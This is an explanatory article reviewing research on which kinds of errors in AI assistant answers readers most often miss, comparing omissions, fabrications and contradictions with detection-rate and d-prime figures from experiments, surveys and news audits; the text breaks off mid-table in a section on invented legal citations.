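# Which kinds of errors in AI answers people miss most often

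## What counts as an error in an AI answer, and how do researchers measure whether readers notice it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting likely next words. Their answers read smoothly whether they are right or wrong, so awkward prose seldom reveals an error. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, 70% said these systems make mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Spotting a specific mistake is harder than knowing that mistakes happen, and readers spot some kinds far more often than others.

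Four kinds of error matter most here. A fabrication is something made up, such as a source or an event that does not exist. A slip is a small wrong value in an otherwise correct statement. An omission is a missing caveat, condition or step that would change what the reader should conclude or do. Flawed reasoning is an argument whose steps do not support its conclusion, even if each sentence sounds right. Contradictions, which are two statements in one answer that cannot both be true, are a useful comparison because a reader can catch them without knowing anything about the subject.

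### One answer with five different errors

The following example is invented. A borrower owes £10,000 at 7% interest, all of it due in a year, and has more than that in a savings account that pays 3%. The borrower gives an AI assistant the loan contract and asks whether to repay now. A correct answer might read:

> You would be better off keeping the loan for now. Repaying it today would save you £700 in interest over the coming year, but you would lose the £300 that the same £10,000 would earn in your savings account. That leaves a saving of £400, which is £100 less than the £500 your lender would charge for early repayment (5% of the balance).

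Each row of the table changes that answer in one way.

| Kind of error | Change to the answer | What a reader needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Adds "Under Regulation 14 of the Household Credit Code, the fee lapses six months before the loan ends." There is no such regulation. | Knowledge of credit law, or a search for the regulation |
| Slip | Gives the fee as 4% | A look at the contract, or a recalculation |
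| Omission | Leaves out the fee and advises "Repay the loan today." | A sense that advice on early repayment should mention fees |
| Flawed reasoning | Keeps every figure but concludes "The 5% fee is lower than the 7% interest, so repaying leaves you better off." | A check of the argument, step by step |
| Contradiction | Opens with "Keep the loan" and ends with "so repay it today" | Attention to both sentences |

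A reader can spot the wrong percentage from the arithmetic, because a 4% fee would come to £400, exactly what the borrower saves by repaying, and there would be no £100 loss. If the later figures had been calculated from the wrong percentage, only checking the contract would reveal the error. Every number in the flawed argument is true, but the comparison ignores the £300 of savings interest that the borrower gives up. The omission leaves only correct statements of fact, so a reader who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong.

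Similar errors appear in real answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists question an AI system about their own papers. The system expanded "BVI" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", then explained the wrong physics. It reported differences of up to 16% between a simulation and an experiment, when the reference gave a range of 1 to 14%. Asked how engineers had tested some microphones, it listed the four measurements correctly but left out the calibration settings needed to interpret them. The researchers separate incorrect answers from incomplete ones because an answer can be one without being the other. The remedies also differ, since a reader can check a wrong claim but has to ask for missing information.

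*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) uses different categories, separating faulty reasoning from faulty knowledge, and from failures to follow instructions or stick to a supplied text. Depending on the study, "hallucination" can mean anything from an invented source to any plausible falsehood. Studies also differ in what they check answers against. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) review tests for automatic error detectors and point out that a statement can be true of the world but unsupported by the document the answer is supposed to follow. For example, a 5% fee might be normal among lenders but wrong for a particular borrower's contract.

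### Detection rates, false alarms and sensitivity

The simplest measure is the detection rate, the share of readers who flag an error that is present. The miss rate is the share who don't flag it. The detection rate can mislead on its own, because a reader who objects to everything will score 100%. Researchers therefore also need answers with no errors. The share of readers who flag something in those answers is the false-alarm rate.

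Suppose two groups of readers judge the loan answer. In each group, 100 people see the version with the error and 100 see the correct version.

| Group | Flag the flawed answer | Flag the correct answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious readers | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.59 |
| Restrained readers | 50 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1.64 |

By detection rate alone the suspicious readers win easily. Yet they object to the correct answer almost as often as to the flawed one. The last column gives their sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", which measures how well people tell flawed answers from sound ones whatever their general readiness to object:

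d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. For the suspicious readers, d′ is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59, and for the restrained readers it is 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64. A d′ of zero means people flag sound and flawed answers equally often.

The formula fails when nobody raises a false alarm, because z of 0% is minus infinity. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of cases. Zero flags from 100 readers then count as 0.5 out of 101, and z becomes about −2.58. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses this fix.

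These tools come from signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues for applying the theory to people who supervise AI, because it separates sensitivity from response bias, a person's tendency to report an error on a given amount of evidence. The distinction matters when training seems to improve detection. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts learned to recognise AI-generated pictures from a set of 50 generated images and only 7 real ones. The researchers checked whether this lopsided set had simply taught the analysts to answer "AI" more often. They found that d′ had risen by 0.36, while the shift in bias was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

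A detection rate alone can overstate how well an observer tells real items from fake ones. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 96.2% of the AI-generated portraits, against 84.7% for human observers. But it recognised only 31.8% of the real photographs as real, against 85.7% for the humans. These overall rates give a d′ of roughly 1.3 for the model and 2.1 for the humans. The best models in the study did beat young adults on d′, so this comparison doesn't show that people outperform models in general.

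### Looking for errors and coming across them

Error detection is prompted when someone has asked the reader to look for errors, and spontaneous when the reader notices one without being asked, while using the answer for something else. Everyday use mostly involves spontaneous detection, but most experiments are closer to testing prompted detection.

Prompting readers to check a text helps them catch errors, but they still miss some. In the proofreading experiments of *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, people caught about 10 percentage points fewer misspellings when asked to concentrate on understanding the text. In *Validation of illustrated texts*, readers often overlooked inconsistencies even under conditions designed to make them monitor what they read.

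Results also depend on whether researchers ask readers about specific kinds of error. In the second phase of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study, ten scientists first commented freely on AI answers about their own papers. One noticed invented citation details, such as false author names or page numbers. The scientists then worked through a list of questions about specific kinds of error, and the researchers counted eight who identified such inventions. Some of the increase may come from the second look, since the list always came after the free comments. Even the free comments were an easier test than ordinary reading, because the scientists knew they were supposed to find shortcomings.

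*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary use. The 180 participants asked an assistant for help with everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a flat, and received answers of about 200 words. Two of every three answers broke one stated requirement, for example by recommending a lock that would arrive in two weeks when the user needed it within one. The researchers told participants to judge the answers against the requirements but never mentioned errors. Participants could request changes in writing, and they named the violation in 38% of the flawed answers when the assistant had replied immediately and 30% when it had first asked clarifying questions, a difference that could be due to chance. They reported a nonexistent violation in only about 1% of all trials.

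The same experiment shows how much the detection rate depends on what counts as noticing. Among people whose assistant had replied at once:

- 38% of the flawed answers drew a written request that named the violation;
- in 43%, participants marked the faulty paragraph for change, though they also marked 19% of the sound paragraphs, often as a matter of taste;
- in 50%, they said they had noticed the problem, once the researchers had explained it to them;
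- in 73%, they said they had noticed it or suspected something.

The later figures depend on memory and may be affected by hindsight. Researchers also can't assume that someone who accepts a faulty answer missed the error. Across the whole experiment, participants who reported noticing the violation still left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time. Overreliance, which means acting on a wrong answer, can therefore occur even when the reader has noticed the error.

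Asking people directly whether a text contains an error raises false alarms as well as detections. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 15.5% of the people who had read an error-free text answered yes to the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" Ticking "yes" takes less conviction than writing out a specific complaint, so prompting alone does not explain the difference from Zheng and colleagues' 1%. Still, a prompted detection rate is best read as an upper estimate of what people catch in daily use.

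Experiments also contain more errors than people meet in daily life. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. As the share of cancerous cells rose, misses fell and false alarms increased. Results from cell images can suggest, but not establish, that reading works the same way. If it does, people who find flaws in two of every three answers will catch a larger share of errors than people whose assistant is usually right.

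### Planted and natural errors

Researchers can plant errors in correct answers or collect the errors that a model makes by itself. With planted errors, they know exactly where each error is and can compare the same text with and without it. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes natural errors as infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to label. For Kamoi and colleagues, 14 expert annotators spent 90 hours on 900 responses, even with tasks designed to elicit errors. Kamoi and colleagues chose natural errors because they believe artificial mistakes "cannot evaluate error detection in realistic settings".

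Planting errors in answers can bias detection rates up or down, depending on how it is done. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), automatic detectors very easily caught artificial errors made by swapping in answers from other questions. They had much more trouble with real errors, which kept the topic and style of a correct answer. Human readers may differ from detectors, but they should also find an error easier to spot when it is plainly out of place, so crude planting probably inflates detection rates. A careful editor could also plant errors subtler than a model's own, which would lower detection rates.

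A less obvious bias comes from the choice of which errors to plant. Before their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested two kinds on 21 people. Six identified the broken requirement, and only one identified a factual error that contradicted the supporting source. The researchers dropped factual errors from the main experiment because, with so few detections, they could hardly have measured a difference between conditions. That was sensible for their purpose, but if others do the same, published detection rates will come disproportionately from errors people can catch.

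To calculate a detection rate for natural errors, researchers need a complete list of the errors in each answer, but whoever draws up the list may overlook the same ones as the readers. The calculation then omits those errors, which makes the detection rate too high. Martin-Boyle and colleagues avoid this problem by counting how many scientists mentioned each kind of error, but their counts do not give the share of errors that the scientists caught.

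### Why surveys cannot settle the matter

Asking users which errors they encounter looks like a cheaper route. The trouble is that people can report only the errors they noticed.

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used language models. Of these users, 68% reported experience of hallucinations, 18% said they had none and 14% were unsure. Among those with experience, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign of a hallucination, and 5% relied on intuition or common sense. These last two figures cover only hallucinations that people noticed. As one participant said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". If a reader missed an invented regulation in a well-written answer, the error would not be reflected in the 58%, and the reader might well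 be among the 18% who reported no experience of hallucinations.

In Kelley and colleagues' survey, 11% of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. The researchers warn that this habit may fail when an answer's only errors are hard to detect, because nothing prompts people to check.

The number of errors people report in surveys also depends on both how common an error is and how easy it is to notice. A user who encounters 10 fabrications and notices half of them, and encounters 50 omissions and notices one in ten, will report five of each, although the omissions were five times as common. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students mentioned citation problems and fabricated information most often. Such errors could be frequent or easy to notice, or teachers could have warned students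 about them. Invented citations are not necessarily easy to spot, since nine of the ten scientists studied by Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not mention any until a question directed them to the citations.

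## Which kinds of error are missed most when they are tested side by side?

The clearest evidence suggests that people miss omissions most. In an experiment published in November 2025 and since revised, Park and colleagues asked 800 people whether an AI system's reasoning contained an error. Of the readers whose text had a planted error, 61% missed an omission, 34% missed a fabrication and 31% missed a contradiction. The researchers did not test slips or treat flawed reasoning as a separate kind, so their ranking leaves out two of the four main kinds of error.

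### How the researchers planted the errors

Park and colleagues took 400 everyday moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short description, from a collection called MORALISE. GPT-4 wrote step-by-step explanations that ended in a verdict such as "morally wrong". The researchers read these explanations and replaced any that already contained an error. To plant an error, they used an AI judge to find a sentence the verdict depended on. They deleted that sentence to make an omission, or reversed its claim to make a contradiction. To make a fabrication, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

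Here is an invented example. The picture shows a car in a disabled parking bay, with nothing on its windscreen.

| Version | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Sound | "Only drivers with a permit may use this bay. This car displays none. Parking there without one takes the space from someone who may need it, so the driver is in the wrong." |
| Omission | Drops "This car displays none." |
| Contradiction | Changes that sentence to "This car displays a valid one", yet still blames the driver for parking without one |
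| Fabrication | Adds "A wheelchair user is waiting behind the car", though the picture shows nobody |

The participants were US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They were split into eight groups of about 100 people. Each person saw one scenario with one explanation, which was either sound or contained one planted error. Half of the groups saw a verdict that matched the majority view recorded in MORALISE, and half saw the opposite verdict. Everyone answered yes or no to the question about errors, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review.

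Each person saw only one text, so nobody could learn from earlier examples what sort of error to expect. The drawback is that the kinds of error were compared across different people, and also across different scenarios, since each scenario contained only one kind of error.

### What readers caught

Combining each detection rate with the false-alarm rate of 15.5% gives the sensitivity, d′. For omissions the sum is −0.27 − (−1.02) = 0.75.

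| Planted error | Detection rate | d′ | Missed the error and relied on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 27.5% |
| Fabrication | 66.3% | 1.44 | 13.0% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 14.5% |

With about 200 readers for each kind of error, the gap of less than 3 points between fabrications and contradictions could easily be due to chance, but the 27-point gap between fabrications and omissions is very unlikely to be. Readers had some ability to tell a text with a missing step from a complete one, but d′, a measure of that ability, was only about half as high as for the other two kinds.

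A third of readers missed the fabrications in this experiment, even though the researchers had asked about errors and the picture was there to check. The common belief that "obvious hallucinations are easy to catch", as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* puts it, may be true, but these fabrications were plausible.

Readers flagged more errors of every kind when they saw the verdict that went against the majority view:

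| Planted error | Flagged, majority verdict | d′ | Flagged, opposite verdict | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – | 27% | – |
| Omission | 31% | 1.25 | 48% | 0.56 |
| Fabrication | 51% | 1.78 | 78% | 1.39 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 1.88 | 82% | 1.53 |

People were worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, as measured by d′, when the verdict was unwelcome. They detected more errors, but their false alarms also rose from 4% to 27%. Park and colleagues suggest that some people treated their disagreement with the verdict as evidence of an error in the reasoning. Some of those false alarms may have been fair, though, because an argument for a conclusion most people reject may well contain a step they would reject too, even if the researchers classed it as sound. People were least sensitive to omissions, whichever verdict they saw.

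The ratings followed a similar pattern. Agreement with the verdict was strongly correlated with trust in the system (0.82, where 1 is a perfect match). Error reports were much more weakly correlated with agreement (−0.29) and trust (−0.45). When the verdict matched the majority view, average agreement was 5.86 out of 7 for complete explanations, 5.15 for those with a missing step, and about 4.65 for those with contradictions or fabrications.

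### Missing an error and relying on the answer

Overlooking an error matters more if the reader then relies on the answer. Park and colleagues counted people as relying on an answer if they reported no error and rated either their agreement or their trust at 5 or more out of 7. By this measure, more than a quarter of the people given an answer with an omission relied on it, about twice the share for either of the other kinds of error.

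People may rely more on answers with omissions because they miss omissions more often, or because those who miss an omission are also more willing to accept the answer. Dividing the share who relied on each kind of answer by the miss rate separates the two explanations. Among people who missed the error, about 45% relied on the answer when it had an omission, 47% when it had a contradiction and 39% when it had a fabrication. On these figures, the extra reliance comes almost entirely from people missing omissions more often.

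However, the paper's appendix gives different figures. It splits the same measure by verdict and reports 42% and 35% for omissions, 11% and 14% for contradictions, and 9% and 12% for fabrications. Each overall figure should lie between its two parts, but none of the three does. If the appendix is right, roughly 64% of the people who missed an omission relied on the answer, compared with 40% for contradictions and 31% for fabrications, so omissions would be both harder to see and more persuasive. In both sets of figures, people miss omissions much more often than the other errors, but how much more often, and why, remains uncertain.

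### Could the design explain the gap?

Part of the gap may come from how the question was worded. The researchers asked about "a factual or logical error", but a text with a missing step may contain neither a false statement nor an invalid inference. A reader could notice the omission, decide that it wasn't an error in that sense, and answer no. When Park and colleagues put the same question to an AI judge, it caught 31% of the omissions. It caught 79% after they gave it definitions of the three kinds of error. People may be less sensitive to wording than a model is, but asking them "Is anything important missing?" might well produce a smaller gap.

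Another difficulty is that people often leave steps out of arguments, and listeners fill them in. In the parking example, anyone looking at the picture can see that the car has no permit, so the shortened explanation loses very little. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have found the missing step too obvious to state. Two people who checked the supposedly sound explanations for the study agreed on 96.6% of them, and most of their disagreements were about borderline omissions.

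The researchers partly answer this. They deleted sentences that mattered to the verdict, and when they excluded borderline cases, omissions were still among the strongest predictors of missing an error and relying on the answer. But a sentence can matter to an argument without its absence misleading anyone. When the verdict matched the majority view, removing a step left readers with a conclusion that most people would accept anyway. By contrast, leaving an early repayment fee out of loan advice can lead a borrower to make the wrong decision. The experiment is therefore better evidence about gaps in an explanation than about missing caveats that would change what a reader does.

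The three kinds of error also differed in how much they disturbed the text. A deletion leaves nothing on the page to notice. Reversing a key sentence adds a false statement and also removes a premise, and an automatic check of the edited texts registered these contradictions as missing steps, though less strongly than the deletions. The researchers kept every edit small but did not match the kinds of error for severity. An invention can be harmless while a missing premise invalidates the whole argument, so a comparison between them can reflect the choice of examples as much as the kind of error.

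Fabrications were also easier to catch because readers could check them against the picture. Most fabrications in AI answers, such as a made-up regulation or journal article, are harder to check. The 66.3% detection rate is therefore likely too high for fabrications that readers cannot check on the spot.

Most of these objections suggest that the gap in everyday answers could be smaller than 27 points. The wording of the question and the obviousness of some missing steps probably lowered the detection rate for omissions, while the picture probably raised the rate for fabrications. These factors would need a large combined effect to close the gap completely, and nothing in the experiment suggests that omissions are easier to catch than fabrications.

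The subject matter also limits the result. Moral judgments can usually be reached by more than one line of reasoning, so a reader can arrive at the verdict without the missing step. In a calculation or a set of medical instructions, every step may be necessary, so a missing one may be easier to notice, at least for someone who knows the procedure. Park and colleagues call for tests in medicine and law.

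### Other comparisons are scarce

Few studies have measured how often people catch two or more kinds of error under the same conditions. Zheng and colleagues did so in a pilot test with only 21 people, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not measure what share of the errors their ten scientists caught.

Testing the same readers on several kinds of error would keep differences between people from affecting the comparison. But a reader who has just found an invented source is likely to check the next source more carefully, so researchers would have to vary the order of the texts and include plenty without errors.

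Researchers running such a test would also have to decide whether to ask readers what kind of error they had seen. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models in three rounds, using separate criteria such as correctness, consistency and support from sources. The evaluators frequently confused these criteria. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features, and wrong answers passed as credible if they were well written. So a reader may notice that something is wrong but put it in the wrong category. The yes-or-no question that Park and colleagues used avoids this problem, because the researchers already knew which error each text contained. But a reader who answered yes may have objected to something other than the planted error.

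### How many errors go unnoticed depends on how many there are

To estimate how many errors slip past readers, multiply the number of errors by the miss rate:

unnoticed errors = number of errors × miss rate

Suppose a set of answers contains ten fabrications and ten omissions. At the miss rates above, readers would overlook about three of the fabrications (10 × 0.337 = 3.4) and about six of the omissions (10 × 0.606 = 6.1). With 20 fabrications and ten omissions, they would overlook more fabrications (6.7) than omissions (6.1). The two numbers would be equal if fabrications were about 1.8 times as common as omissions. The harm also depends on the consequences of each error, since overlooking one drug interaction can do more harm than overlooking a dozen invented page numbers.

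Park and colleagues argue that omissions are the worst kind of error because readers miss them most and AI models make them most often. Their evidence about models is much weaker than their evidence about readers. In the 2025 version, they had an AI judge label explanations from six models and reported omission rates of 36–42% for the commercial ones. Freely downloadable models had higher rates of fabrications and contradictions, at 25–41%. The revised version covers newer models and reports omission rates of 56–68%.

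Its appendix, however, reports that only 23% of the explanations by GPT-5.2, one of those models, contained any error, so omissions could not have appeared in 56–68% of them. The figures are compatible if 56–68% is the share of errors that were omissions. In that case, if the range applies to GPT-5.2, between 13% and 16% of its explanations had an omission.

Even that may be too high. When the researchers gave the judge explanations that people had already checked and found sound, it reported errors in 20% of them, so a model that made no mistakes would appear to have an error rate of 20%, close to GPT-5.2's 23%. Correcting for the judge's false alarms and misses lowers GPT-5.2's rate to around 4 or 5%. This correction is rough because the judge may behave differently on other texts. The reported sample also raises doubt, because 23% of the stated 50 scenarios would be 11.5 explanations.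 In the 2025 version, however, people who reviewed a sample of the judge's labels agreed with more than 90% of them. Until someone resolves these differences, the claim that models make more omissions than other errors needs support from other evidence.

### How common each kind is in news and search answers

Audits by human experts are a better guide to how often errors occur, although few sort errors into the kinds that matter here. One of the largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers and found that 45% had at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially affect the reader's understanding. With lesser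 problems included, the share was 81%.

The counts for the four assistants add up as follows:

| What the journalists rated | Significant problems | Lesser problems | Kinds of error included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 31% | 25% | Claims that the cited source does not support, invented attributions, missing sources |
| Factual accuracy | 17% | 31% | Slips, outdated facts, false claims |
| Context | 14% | 31% | Omissions |
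| Direct quotations (1,053 answers that had them) | 12% | 28% | Invented, altered or misattributed quotations |

The EBU found significant accuracy problems in 20% of answers, counting both faulty quotations and factual errors. On that basis, inaccuracy looks clearly more common than missing context. The difference nearly disappears if lesser problems count too, since 48% of answers had some factual inaccuracy and 45% lacked some context.

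Some errors are easier to spot than others. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotations that appear to be fabricated and altered a third. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer, a contradiction that readers can spot without outside knowledge. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both numbers came from the source, but the answer left out that researchers had been able to investigate only 29 of those events in detail. This made 25 out of 29 look like 25 out of 219, and a reader would need to open the source to find the mistake.

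The most common kind of error depends on the product. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%. Copilot, which gave the shortest answers, had significant context problems in 23% of them and significant factual errors in 18%. The mix also changes over time. In the BBC's own tests, significant context problems fell from 22% to 13% of answers between December 2024 and mid-2025, while accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%. Companies have since replaced the models behind those answers, so the mid-2025 percentages should not be used as current error rates.

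The audit may also undercount the errors that are hardest to see. Journalists sometimes needed several hours to check one answer, and staff at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle said they noticed factual errors and missing nuance only when they looked more closely. Project teams then reviewed every significant problem a journalist had reported, which could remove false alarms but not catch omissions the journalist had overlooked.

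In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing the October 2025 results. More recent audits are narrower. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and examined their answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. Recurring faults included outdated facts and missing caveats. For instance, several chatbots described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

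Language can affect the risk of slips. In *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, researchers at Stanford HAI tested six chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Yet nine of the ten sites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, and such sites may report different figures from local sites.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, became more accurate between October 2025 and February 2026, but their links fully supported a smaller share of the correct answers. The AI company Oumi tested them with 4,326 searches from a standard set of factual questions, according to a New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Among the correct answers, the share whose linked pages did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine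 out of ten times, study finds*. Correct answers without full support therefore grew from about 31% to 51% of all answers. A reader who followed the links would often have been unable to tell a correct answer from an invented one.

Search summaries also did worse than chatbots in a test described in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026). NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories. Tests like this count the false claims that an answer repeats, so an answer that rejects the falsehood but leaves out an important qualification can still pass.

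Combining the broadcasters' audit with the miss rates from Park and colleagues gives a rough estimate of which problems readers miss most. Out of 100 news answers, about 20 would have a significant accuracy problem and 14 a significant lack of context. If readers missed inaccuracies as often as they missed fabrications in the experiment, they would miss about seven, compared with about eight of the answers that lacked context. Readers would miss slightly more omissions, even though omissions are less common. This estimate is fragile because many of the inaccuracies were outdated facts or wrong numbers, for which the experiment provides no miss rate. If readers miss more than about 42% of those, they would miss more inaccuracies than omissions.

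## Why do people catch wild inventions but accept invented sources and details?

People seem to spot inventions largely by how strange they look, and an invented source can look ordinary. In Park and colleagues' experiment, readers missed about a third of the fabrications even though they could check them against a picture. Readers who have only the text can do much worse.

### A violet Sun and a neon green one

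In an early experiment on this question, *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people in the US to rate answers written by GPT-3.5, a model OpenAI then used in ChatGPT. The researchers had the model write one correct and two false answers to each of 54 general-knowledge questions. They meant one false answer to contain subtle inventions, which they called a minor hallucination, and the other to contain substantial, noticeable ones, which they called a major hallucination.

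One question was what colour the Sun looks from space, and the correct answer was white. The minor fabrication was "a pale violet hue". The major one was that space agencies keep the colour a closely guarded secret and that it is "a brilliant shade of neon green".

Each participant saw 18 answers in random order, six of each type, and rated them from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). With every answer, about half also saw a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

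| Average accuracy rating | Correct answers | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

Participants could tell the three types apart to some extent. But with or without the warning, they rated the minor fabrications above the midpoint of 3 on average, meaning they thought them more accurate than inaccurate. They detected 25% of the minor fabrications and 48% of the major ones without a warning, and 32% and 57% with one.

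The warning lowered people's ratings of minor fabrications but hardly changed their ratings of correct answers, so the gap between the two grew from 0.69 to 0.87 points. Still, warned readers missed about two thirds of the minor fabrications, and they were no less willing to "like" or share false answers than people who saw no warning. Participants saw the warning during a session of about 16 minutes. A notice that people see under every chat, every day, may well have less effect.

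The difference between minor and major fabrications is partly built into the design, since the researchers asked for the minor ones to be subtle and the major ones to be noticeable. The more informative result is that readers who had no warning, but knew they were rating accuracy, missed three quarters of the subtle ones.

### False is not the same as strange

A pale violet Sun and a neon green one are both false. They differ mainly in how odd they sound, especially when one of them comes with a story about secretive space agencies. How false a claim is and how implausible it looks are separate properties, and any combination is possible:

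| | Looks ordinary | Looks strange |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | Swallowed chewing gum usually passes through the body. | The Sun looks white from space (to a reader who pictures it as yellow). |
| **False** | A court ruling that does not exist, with a normal case name, date and page number | The Sun looks neon green from space. |

A reader who judges claims by how strange they sound will catch the claim that the Sun is neon green, may wrongly reject the true claim that it is white, and has no reason to question an invented court ruling. Yet the ruling is entirely false, because no real document matches any part of it. A slip, such as the wrong date for a real ruling, looks just as ordinary but is almost entirely true.

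People's reasons for judging AI answers false suggest why invented sources are so hard to spot. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants for their reasons, 71% mentioned unverifiable claims, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. An invented citation may have none of these faults. Its author, year and page number make it look like the most verifiable part of the answer. Readers will discover that it doesn't exist only if they look it up or know the field well enough to recognize it as fake.

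### Search results help, but many inventions still pass

If people need to look something up to catch a plausible invention, search results should help. Nahar, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) with 560 people and answers from three newer models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to run a search themselves, starting from a query the researchers had typed in.

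One question was what happens if you swallow gum. The answer with the minor fabrication correctly described gum as generally passing through the digestive system, but falsely added that it "can often form a blockage in the intestines". In the answer with the major fabrication, the gum wrapped itself around the internal organs and caused uncontrollable laughter.

| Average accuracy rating | Correct answers | Minor fabrications | Major fabrications |
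|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three fixed results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant's own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, readers rated minor fabrications only 0.32 points below correct answers. The gap roughly doubled to 0.62 when they saw a fixed set of search results, and reached 0.74 when they searched for themselves. Searching for themselves also raised their ratings of correct answers, but seeing the fixed results did not. The researchers suspect that people distrust an AI system that presents evidence for its own claims.

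Minor fabrications still scored well above the midpoint, even though about nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer. One likely reason is that a page can give the correct answer without addressing the invented detail. Someone who reads that gum passes through the body has confirmed the first half of the false answer, and may not notice that the page doesn't mention frequent blockages.

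Enjoying analytical thinking did not help people catch subtle inventions either. Participants who enjoyed it more gave lower ratings to major fabrications, but not to minor ones. They were also more confident in their judgments of all three types of answer. This fits the idea that careful reading exposes an invention only if something in the text seems odd.

The experiment doesn't measure how often people open sources in daily life, because participants in the third group had to search and upload a screenshot of the results. That rate matters a great deal for invented citations, because if one reader in ten looks one up, at most about one in ten will discover that it is invented, apart from the few who already know the literature. Some people in Kelley and colleagues' survey said they check only what looks suspicious, and they will seldom look up an invented citation.

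In a follow-up with more recent models, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 2026) had 599 people rate answers written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This time they used only one type of false answer. Among people whose assistant always gave an answer, the average rating was 3.98 for correct answers and 3.06 for fabricated ones.

When people had no warning, search results or refusals, correct answers received an average rating of 3.98 in all three studies. Ratings of false answers ranged from 2.56 to 3.66. The studies used different models, instructions and sets of questions, so they can't show whether newer models write more convincing falsehoods. But they suggest that people's belief in a false answer depends heavily on how it is written.

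Some participants in the 2026 study also encountered an assistant that sometimes refused to answer. They were more satisfied with fabricated answers than with refusals, even though they rated the fabrications as less accurate than correct answers. People may therefore prefer an answer they doubt to no answer.

### Invented cases in court

None of these three experiments tested invented sources as a separate kind of error. The best evidence on those comes from professionals who passed them on. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where someone relied on AI-invented material. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Lee keeps a narrower British list, which includes suspected cases and reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination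 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge penalised two lawyers in 2023 for a brief that cited rulings made up by ChatGPT. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, sorts the errors in such filings into kinds, and the *Mata* brief had three of them:

| Kind of error | Number in *Mata* | What a reader must do to find it |
|---|---|---|
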